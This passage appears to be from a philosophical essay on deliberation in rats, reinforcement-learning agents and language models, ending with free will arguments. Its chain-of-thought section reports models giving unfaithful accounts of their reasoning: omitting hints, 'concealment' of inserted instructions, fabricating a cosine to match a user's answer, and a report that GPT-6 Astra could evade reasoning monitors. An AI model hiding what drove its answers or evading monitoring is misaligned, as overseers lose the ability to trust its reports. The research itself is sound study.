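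Recordings from the hippocampus make the stronger interpretation more plausible. Place cells in this brain region are each most active when the rat is in a particular part of the maze. Once researchers know which cell matches which place, they can estimate the rat's position from the activity alone. In 2007, Johnson and Redish reported that when a rat paused at a junction, its place cells fired as if it were travelling down the possible paths ahead. Redish discussed these "sweeps" again in a 2016 review of vicarious trial and error.

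A sweep down each path is close to what forward search would look like in a brain, but it shows at most that the rat represents where the paths go. To deliberate, the rat also has to evaluate what it would find there, and that evaluation has to affect which way it turns. Sweeps could instead help the rat keep track of its surroundings, or accompany a decision that another part of the brain is making.

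Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, note that sweeps, like the pausing, appear early in learning and soon disappear. Their simulated rat in a T-maze also shifts from deliberate to habitual choice. The simulation shows that a system that weighs the benefits of deliberation against those of habit could behave this way, but it can't show that real rats use their sweeps to choose.

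Damaging the hippocampus is a more direct test. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) reports that rats with such damage chose less accurately in a task where the reward's location kept changing. Rats given sham surgery paused more before they had found the reward than afterwards. So the hippocampus matters for this kind of choice, but rats with this damage have lost much more than their sweeps, and they may have forgotten where the food was. Neither the lesions nor the fact that sweeps and pauses occur together shows that sweeps cause choices. To show that, an experimenter would have to disrupt or redirect the sweeps at the junction, leave the rat's memory of the maze intact, and find that the rat then turned a different way.

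### Giving the same tests to a program

Simulations by Akam and colleagues show that the two-step task can be given to an artificial agent unchanged, but their results also limit what passing it would establish. If a program shows the model-based pattern, its choices reflect something about the task's structure, but four fixed rules may be enough to produce them. Keeping the pattern after the transitions reverse is a harder test, though a program might still pass it by learning a separate set of rules for each arrangement, if it met both often enough in training.

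The devaluation test can also be used on programs, provided the program can learn that an outcome has become bad without taking the action that leads to it. The equivalent of making an animal sick would be to let the program collect the berries elsewhere and give it a negative reward for them. The equivalent of feeding an animal until it is full works only if the designers have built in something like hunger, since many programs get as much reward for the thousandth pellet as for the first. Experimenters could also switch off the program's learning during the test so that no choice affects the next one, which they can't do with a rat.

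This test doesn't work in the usual way on a program whose weights are frozen throughout. The program can adjust only if its inputs include the new value of the berries or it can store a record of the bad meal in memory. Otherwise it will fail, however many steps it searches ahead, because it has no information about the change.

If a program passed, this would establish that its choice depends on what the outcome is worth now and on some stored link between the action and the outcome. The lever program and DQN would fail. A program with a successor representation would pass, so experimenters should also change the route, as with the cheese in the passage. They should test the program immediately as well as after a delay, since a program like Dyna could use the delay to revise its values. A program that passed all these tests at once, with foods and routes it had never met in training, would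 very probably be using a model to predict where its actions lead. The robot with the enormous table would pass without such a model, but nobody could build it.

Pausing is the least useful of these signs in a machine. Many programs do the same amount of calculation for every move, whether easy or hard, and a slow reply may only mean that the computer is busy. The sweeps have a better counterpart, because researchers can look for predicted outcomes inside a trained network. They can also alter only one prediction and see whether the program changes its choice.

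## Whether trained networks and language models deliberate

An engineer who writes a search procedure into a program knows that the program searches. Most neural networks have no search procedure written into them. Training adjusts their weights until the outputs are good, and often nobody knows how the finished network produces them. It may have learned to plan, or only to react well in very many situations.

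Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, but a written plan may have no effect on the answer, and a network could plan without writing anything down. So evidence that a system plans isn't evidence that it does so through its written reasoning. Even evidence that it does wouldn't settle whether the system is a genuine agent.

### Reading a plan inside a network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure, but they did give it some time to calculate by having it run through its three layers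 three times before each move.

Other researchers had already found that networks of this design solve more puzzles when given extra time and do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which uses search. This looks like planning, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal workings. They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

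The researchers guessed that the network might encode two facts about each square, namely the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact is labelled up, down, left, right or never. The researchers found the correct labels by letting the network finish the puzzle and checking its moves. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple formula, to predict these labels from the network's internal activity before the moves happened.

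In each layer, the network stores 32 numbers for every square. The probe has 32 weights for each label. It multiplies each stored number by the matching weight, adds up the results, and predicts the label with the highest total. If *g* stands for the stored numbers and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> for the weights of label *k*, then

score of *k* = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · *g*

A probe with 5 × 32 = 160 weights is far too small to solve Sokoban, so if it predicts well, the network must already have done most of the computation needed for the prediction. The probes did predict well, and much better than probes given the board instead of the network's activity.

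Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. The paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some puzzles the network started with a short but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers also made the network stand still for the first five moves, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of calculation. Over those rounds, the arrows matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

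### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, just as the sweeps in a rat's hippocampus might not affect where the rat turns. To test whether the network uses the plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the stored numbers for squares on the short route, and added its weights for a direction to the stored numbers for the first square of the long route.

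For example, suppose the network stores only two numbers for a square, (1, 0), and the probe's weights are (2, −1) for "up" and (0, 3) for "never". The scores are 2 for "up" and 0 for "never". Adding the weights for "never" changes the stored numbers to (1, 3), which lowers the score for "up" to −1 and raises the score for "never" to 9.

The researchers counted a change as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. They tested changes on 200 puzzles with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box, and compared the probe's weights with random weights of similar size.

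| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified a direction for only the first square of the long route, and they stopped adding it once the player or box had moved on. They kept blocking the short route, but the network had to work out the rest of the long one. In their examples, the arrows also changed to form a new connected path. This is good evidence that the network acts on a plan and that the intervention did not just force a different next move.

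The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. The network may drop a blocked route because it can't extend that route to a target, without comparing it with anything. Still, the network represents a possible course of action, abandons it before moving, and acts differently as a result. That is deliberation in at least a minimal sense, and it involves more foresight than the smiling and frowning tags of projective simulation.

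The Sokoban player also shows that the term "model-free" can be misleading. It describes how the designers built and trained a network, but a network that began without a model can learn to predict where its actions lead. A network with fixed weights can also do more than react by reflex. This one made new plans for unfamiliar puzzles, including some in which walls appeared and disappeared.

It is unclear how far the result generalises. The network stores its numbers in a grid that matches Sokoban's, which probably made the plans easier for the network to learn and certainly made them easier for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a second kind of network. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

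### Must a capable agent have a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

In the theorem, an agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal may be a sequence, such as reaching room 12 and then the charging socket, or a choice between sequences. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its probability of achieving a goal may fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

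Suppose an action leads from one situation to another with probability *P*. The theorem says that anyone who has the agent's policy can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The better the agent is at long tasks, the more accurately its policy reflects how the world works. For *P* = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.20 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, about 0.06 at depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001.

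The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two outcomes. In a simplified example, a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and the door opens three times in four. An engineer tells the robot to press a green button if it will aim for more than 60 openings, and a red one if it will aim for 60 or fewer. A capable robot presses green. The engineer repeats the instruction with thresholds of 65, 70 and so on, and the robot switches to red at about 75. She has learned the probability that the door opens from the robot's choices, without looking inside the robot.

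This doesn't work if the agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent needs to know that the west door is more likely to open than the east one, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if it always chooses perfectly.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and fixed rules, that the agent can see everything relevant, and that every situation can be reached from every other. Sokoban breaks the last condition, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents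 that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. One of the two delivery robots has a planner, and the other only looks up the planner's actions in a table. If the table covered enough goals, the engineer could put the same questions to both robots and recover the same probabilities. "Containing a model" here means that the policy holds enough information for someone to reconstruct one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one.

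The theorem is therefore weak evidence about deliberation, but it limits what a system can do without knowledge of its world. If Richens and colleagues are right, Brooks's approach of connecting perception directly to action can produce a robot that is good at particular jobs, but an agent that is good at many long tasks must somehow have learned the effects of its actions.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

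A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its researchers had guessed that Claude wrote poems more or less word by word, without looking for a rhyme until near the end of a line.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

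When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It usually rearranged the whole line so that the new ending made sense. In the couplet about the carrot, changing the features anywhere except the line break had no effect on the last word. The planned word also influenced words earlier in the line, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

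This resembles Bratman's account of planning, in which someone settles on an end and then works out the means. It is less clear that the model deliberated about the end. Two candidate words were active and the model used one of them, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model predicted the line each word would lead to and compared those lines.

The finding also rests on limited evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans. They got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They mainly analysed a simplified replacement for the model, so their strongest evidence comes from changing the original model.

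### Reasoning in writing

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Developers train so-called reasoning models to write long chains of thought, largely by reinforcement learning.

Suppose such a model controls the delivery robot. At the locked door it writes that the lift is faster than the west door but often breaks down, so it should take the west door. The text the model writes becomes part of its input for the next token, so it can serve as a working memory even though the weights don't change. If the decision depends on this text, the model has considered two options before acting on one. It would also satisfy the classical definition, since its beliefs about the doors are explicit statements that an engineer can read. But if the model had already chosen the west door and wrote the text to fit, the text played no part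 in the decision.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists that nearly always include a certain item. For example, over 99% of answers include Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. In one version the reason was hostile (Einstein is human, and the model hates humans), and in the other it was more plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused his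 name). They used 50 questions, with 100 answers from each model in each condition, and then asked the models why the item was missing.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item in list, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item in list, hostile reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item in list, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Model cites the hostile reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
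| Model cites the plausible reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows show that reasoning text can control an answer, but not that it usually does, because the inserted sentence is an order as well as a reason. A model that follows "avoid Einstein" may be carrying out an instruction without weighing any reasons.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It studies a model that reasons in writing before making navigation decisions, and replacing the reasoning changed the decisions. To check that the model wasn't just copying words like "turn right", the researchers kept the reasoning plausible but reversed the direction it recommended. The model could still have copied the reversed conclusion, though. A better test would change one of the considerations, for example by making the lift reliable, and let the model draw its own conclusion.

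### Changing a single step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, come close to this. They gave small models chains of facts about invented names. A simplified prompt says that Dax's teacher is Wug, Wug's neighbour is Fep and Zib's neighbour is Mol, and asks for the neighbour of Dax's teacher. The model writes "Wug" as its first step and then answers "Fep". If an experimenter changes the written step to "Zib" and the model uses that step, it should answer "Mol".

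The real puzzles had two to six steps. When the researchers changed the text of a step, the model Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. In a stricter test, they left the text alone and replaced only the network's internal activity at the words of that step, using activity from a run in which the step was different. The model then gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced the activity at random positions. Replacing the activity at the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so the written steps carried nearly all of the effect that the method could detect.

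Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models depend on their stated steps, since a model may just be rereading a text that has become inconsistent. That may not be a fault in the test, because someone who works out a sum on paper also depends on her written steps by rereading them. Both tests show that the reasoning mattered in this model. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, used its steps less as the puzzles got harder; the stricter test succeeded in 68% of cases at two steps and 30% at six.

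These puzzles are a favourable case, because nobody can answer them without going through the steps. In longer and more natural reasoning, changing one step often leaves the answer the same. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model can recover the answer from the other steps if one is missing. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning had no effect. For example, the delivery robot might still choose the west door after someone deleted the sentence about the lift, if a later sentence mentioned the lift again.

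### When the answer comes before the reasoning ends

Another way to tell reasoning from commentary is to find out when the model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their internal activity as they reasoned. On fairly easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the text could, so the models had apparently settled on an answer and kept writing as if they hadn't. On difficult science questions, the text looked more like real reasoning. Sudden changes of direction in the text occurred almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large change in the likely answer.

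Stopping the models once the probes were confident shortened the reasoning by up to 80% on the easy questions and up to 30% on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several model families. The answer typically shifts among provisional guesses and then stabilizes, often within a single step, and the remaining steps don't change its probability.

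So a single chain of thought can contain both deliberation and commentary. The commentary should not count against the deliberation that came before it. A person who has decided on the west door may go on explaining why, and the explanation doesn't undo the comparison she made before. But because some of a chain of thought may be commentary, its length is a poor measure of how much deliberation took place.

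### Do models report what influenced them?

Another test is whether the written reasoning mentions a known influence on the answer. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hints. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

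Young repeated the test on twelve models, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and the same kinds of hints. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*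 (2025) found mismatches even on ordinary questions without planted hints.

A model that omits a hint may still have deliberated. Someone who favours a restaurant because a friend likes it may compare prices and menus carefully without mentioning the friend. The model's omission shows only that its text is an incomplete account of what led to the answer. Hao and colleagues found that models whose answers clearly followed an inserted sentence rarely cited it afterwards. They call this concealment and point to internal activity associated with deception, but a model that is bad at explaining its own answers would also leave the sentence out.

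Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example of such a failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

In another example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate this cosine internally. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. Changing the user's suggestion changed the cosine it gave. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the correct value whatever the user suggested.

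In both the false cosine example and the rhyme example, the model starts with an ending and works backwards to a text that leads there. This is a sensible way to plan a poem, but in a calculation it produces an argument for a conclusion the model already had. A model can therefore plan its written reasoning without using that reasoning to reach its answer.

These tests are harder to run on the leading commercial models. Hao and colleagues left them out because their developers don't publish the full reasoning text, so much of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic states that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects its later behaviour well. OpenAI reports that models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers instructed them to. According to Forkast, a news site, Astra also repeats some of its internal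 calculations in a way that leaves less readable traces. If so, Astra might do some of its deliberating without any text, as the Sokoban player does.

### Games without instructions

A model may do well on familiar questions because it learned suitable responses in training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, makes this less likely by using unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore to find out how the game works and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all the games.

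When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize tested both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons:

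| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although Astra did better with none than with a little. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the other harness, which suggests that most failures came from losing track of earlier work. Taking away the preserved reasoning lowered the score, so the comparison resembles a causal test of reasoning. But the two harnesses also differ in how they handle long conversations, so the drop can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

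Astra's notes are more direct evidence of planning. In them, Astra recorded where objects were and how they interacted, using a compact notation it made up as it went. In one note it listed three steps in order: extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and shorten the first to length 1. With the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. A system that learned only by trying actions and repeating the rewarded ones would be very unlikely to do this in a game it had never seen.

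ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes and added rules for fighting and the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is forward search through a model of the world, like R-Max's, except that Astra itself wrote the model and the search procedure. Here the deliberation belongs to Astra and its programs together, since the programs do the searching.

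Other systems reach high scores because people designed them to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, whose developers reported a score of 100% on the public games in July 2026. Tycho can use a separate component to build a runnable model of the game, test the model against the evidence and plan with it. Its score isn't comparable with Astra's scores, which come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

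ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also analyzed Astra's notes without altering them. An experimenter could change one rule in the notes, writing that a mechanism turns left when it really turns right, and see whether Astra's next moves followed the false rule. That would show whether Astra chooses its moves by consulting the notes or uses them to record plans it has formed elsewhere.

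### From planning to agency

Passing that test would not prove that Astra is a genuine agent. Davoody Beni would probably count it as one, since he defines agents by their ability to model the results of different possible actions. Butlin would ask what kind of learning produced its behaviour. Barandiaran would count neither Astra nor the Sokoban player as an agent, because nothing that happens in their games matters to them. All three could hold these views and still accept the evidence from the probes and the notes.

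The games in ARC-AGI-3 show the remaining disagreement clearly. Nobody tells Astra the goal of a game, so it has to work that out. But it doesn't decide whether to pursue the goal, and some philosophers deny that language models have any goals of their own.

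## Whether deliberation needs chance or an open future

If engineers start the delivery robot's planner twice in exactly the same state at the locked door, it will compare the west door with the lift and choose the west door both times. It considers two options, but its code, memory and inputs allow only one outcome. Libertarians in the free will debate think that free choice exists and requires some events to be undetermined, so they would deny that the robot chose freely. Compatibilists think that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it.

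Hans Briegel, one of the two physicists who developed projective simulation, and the philosopher Thomas Müller think the problem arises for agency much more basic than human free will. In 2015 they posed it as a dilemma about whether anything that happens can be an agent's doing. Suppose a book falls off a table and we want to attribute the fall to the cat. If earlier events determined the fall, they settled it long before the cat was born, so she seems to have made no real difference. If nothing determined it, it seems to have been luck, and so not her doing either. Since one of the two must be true, it seems that no agent ever does anything.

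### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave both halves of this dilemma their best-known form. His consequence argument, from 1983, concerns the first half:

1. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything that anyone does.
2. Nobody has any choice about the remote past.
3. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about what anyone does.

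The last step relies on the rule that N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*) together imply N*q*, where N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. If *p* is the past plus the laws and *q* is the robot's taking the west door, the rule implies that the robot had no choice about taking it.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to the rule in 1996. In it, a woman has a coin in her pocket and doesn't toss it. Nobody has a choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, since tossing it would not guarantee heads, and the same is true of tails. With one further harmless assumption, the rule implies that nobody has a choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails. But the woman does have a choice about that, because she could toss it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired his argument with a stricter reading of "no choice", so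 the debate continued.

Compatibilists more often question what having a choice requires. David Lewis replied in 1981 that someone whose act was determined may still have been able to act differently. If she had, the past or the laws would have been slightly different, but it doesn't follow that she could have caused either to change. In a plainer sense, the robot could have taken the lift because it would have done so if the lift had been more reliable. Van Inwagen's supporters will answer that the lift wasn't reliable and the robot had no choice about that. The two sides disagree about whether "could have" means possible with everything exactly as it was, or possible with something relevant changed.

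Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, write that they are quite convinced that determinism rules out free agency, and they count the consequence argument among the good arguments for this. They don't defend that view in the paper, but try to answer the other half of the dilemma, the claim that indeterminism rules out free agency too.

### The replay argument

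In his replay argument, van Inwagen (2000) imagines that Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth, and that she tells the truth although nothing determined that she would. God then returns the universe to its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, many times over. Alice tells the truth in some replays and lies in others, and the proportions settle at, say, 70% and 30%. Since everything about Alice was the same at the start of each replay, nothing about her explains why she told the truth this time, and her choice seems to be a matter of chance.

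Adding chance to a program therefore doesn't obviously help. In his work on machine creativity, Briegel had already conceded that an agent with a randomised program is still controlled by that program, and that random action isn't free action, but he argued that it matters where the chance occurs.

### A cat beside a desk

Müller and Briegel give the example of a cat sitting on the floor while her owner types at a sunny desk. She will either jump onto the desk or walk away. They use projective simulation to model her choice as a random walk through memory. The walk starts with the warmth of the sunny patch. From there, she either jumps or recalls getting attention when she disturbed her owner. From that memory, she either jumps or recalls her owner brushing her off the desk. From this last memory, she either walks away or returns to the thought of the warm patch. For simplicity, every branch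 has probability 1/2.

| What the cat recalls | Probability | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1/2 | Jumps |
| Warmth, attention | 1/4 | Jumps |
| Warmth, attention, being brushed off | 1/8 | Walks away |
| The same three, then warmth again | 1/8 | Starts again |

If *p* is her overall probability of jumping, then *p* = 3/4 + *p*/8, so *p* = 6/7. She walks away with probability 1/7.

An outside observer who replayed the scene would see only those two numbers. Müller and Briegel argue that this leaves out what makes the action hers. When she walks away, she has just recalled being brushed off. Her past also shaped the connections in her memory, so in a cat with real experience the branches would not all be equally likely. Each random step leads from one of her memories to another, and its result can change those memories for the future.

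They also think the replay argument gets the alternatives wrong. While the cat is recalling the attention she got, the alternative to jumping is to go on thinking. She can walk away only after she has recalled something that counts against jumping. On average, she takes about 2.8 steps before jumping and 4.4 before walking away.

Müller and Briegel use "free agency" for something between merely causing an event and being morally responsible for it. They don't claim that the cat has the kind of free will that matters for praise and blame. Someone who steps on your toes on a bus because another passenger pushed her has only caused your pain. If she did it absent-mindedly, she acted, though she didn't mean to hurt you. A free agent in this sense has to influence events, respond in ways that aren't rigid, adapt through learning, and be flexible in a way that makes sense for the agent itself.

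The condition about rigidity is ambiguous. It could require only that an agent can respond differently to the same input, which the lever program does without chance because its stored numbers change. Or it could require that the agent could respond differently with the same input and the same internal state, which is possible only with chance. Müller and Briegel point out that their model meets this stricter condition, but a compatibilist has no reason to accept it as part of the definition of free agency.

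### Adding up the paths

One can restate the replay argument so that it takes the inner steps into account. Suppose the delivery robot uses projective simulation instead of its planner. At the locked door, it recalls a quick ride in the lift with probability 0.6 and a breakdown with probability 0.4. After recalling the quick ride it takes the lift half the time, and after recalling the breakdown a quarter of the time. Otherwise it goes to the west door. The probability that it takes the lift is

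0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

If a coin weighted to land heads four times in ten replaced the walk through memory, the robot would go to the lift just as often. So a critic can say that the walk is an elaborate way of tossing that coin.

Müller and Briegel anticipated this objection in 2015 and gave three replies. The first is that the robot's probabilities come from its past experience. It takes the lift 40% of the time because of what happened on earlier rides, so its behaviour makes sense as that robot's own.

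The second is that the single probability of 0.4 is only a summary. Between finding the locked door and going to the lift, the robot recalls something, and what it recalls affects what it does, so no random event leads straight from the door to the lift.

When the robot learns, this difference affects its later choices. For example, the connections from the locked door might have weights of 6 to the quick ride and 4 to the breakdown. Those from the quick ride might have weights of 1 to the lift and 1 to the west door, and those from the breakdown 1 to the lift and 3 to the west door. If the robot recalls the quick ride, takes the lift and earns a reward of 1, both connections it used gain 1, and its probability of taking the lift next time rises from 0.4 to about 0.52. If it recalled the breakdown before taking the lift, the same reward would raise the probability only to about 0.45. A coin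 toss that settled only whether to take the lift would leave out which memory the robot recalled, and so would leave out this effect.

The third reply is that agents are open systems. A cosmic ray might hit the robot during a replay and change its probabilities, so Müller and Briegel doubt that a replay has well-defined probabilities unless one specifies the state of the whole universe. This reply seems weak because van Inwagen's God resets the whole universe, so a cosmic ray that arrives in only some replays is one more chance event that affects how often the robot takes the lift.

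The first two replies answer the charge that the robot's behaviour is erratic well, but they don't explain why it took the lift this time rather than the west door, since its history would have been the same either way. Müller and Briegel accept this, but deny that every explanation has to rule out the alternative. They tell a joke about a mother who gives her son two ties. When he wears one, she asks what was wrong with the other. The son can have a reason for wearing one tie without having a reason against the other.

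That is convincing for ties and lifts but less so for Alice. People want to praise her for telling the truth rather than lying, and chance seems to have determined which she did. Müller and Briegel leave open whether moral responsibility raises further problems.

### What true chance would add

Computers usually imitate chance with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula whose results look irregular. A simple version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on.

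The robot can divide these numbers by 16 and use the results to select which memories to recall, so the starting number determines in advance what it recalls and does. If it starts from 7, it first gets 0.375, which is below 0.6, so it recalls the quick ride. It then gets 0.0625, which is below 0.5, so it takes the lift. If it starts from 10, it gets 0.3125 and then 0.75, so it recalls the quick ride but goes to the west door.

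In 2015 Müller and Briegel conceded that an agent using pseudo-random numbers would behave similarly in most situations. Their first two replies apply equally well to such an agent, since it has the same kind of history, recalls the same things before it acts, and learns from its rewards in the same way. If those facts make an action the agent's own, then an action can be the agent's own without true chance.

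They answered that the hidden formula would be related to the agent's development only by accident and wouldn't help anyone understand what the agent does. That seems right, but the same is true of a radioactive atom. The robot's memories and their probabilities explain its choice in the same way whether a formula or an atom selects the next memory. In 2018 they added that a pseudo-random version would rule out straightforward quantum extensions of the model. That gives engineers a reason to prefer true chance, but no reason to think agency requires it.

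In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, Hadley concludes that no conceivable test could distinguish an undetermined agent from a complicated automaton. His claim is too strong for simple generators, since anyone who worked out the toy formula could predict the robot's next choice. But if the generator is good enough, an observer who doesn't know the starting number has no practical way to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

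True chance does have one clear practical advantage, because nobody can predict it by learning a formula. Müller and Briegel mention encryption, and animals such as cockroaches that escape predators by running in unpredictable directions. But the predator's ignorance is what protects the cockroach, so choosing directions by a formula would work just as well if the predator couldn't work the formula out.

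Otherwise, true chance adds only that more than one future was really possible. This matters a great deal if the consequence argument is sound, but hardly at all if it isn't. Müller and Briegel's position on this point became more modest. In 2015 they thought physics gave excellent reasons to believe the world is indeterministic, and *Stochastic libertarianism* (Müller and Briegel, 2016) presented a theory of free agency based on chance. By 2018 they assumed nothing about whether determinism is true, noted that quantum mechanics also has a deterministic interpretation, and claimed only that free agency is possible in a world with chance. Their model supports that claim well but does not show that free agency needs chance.

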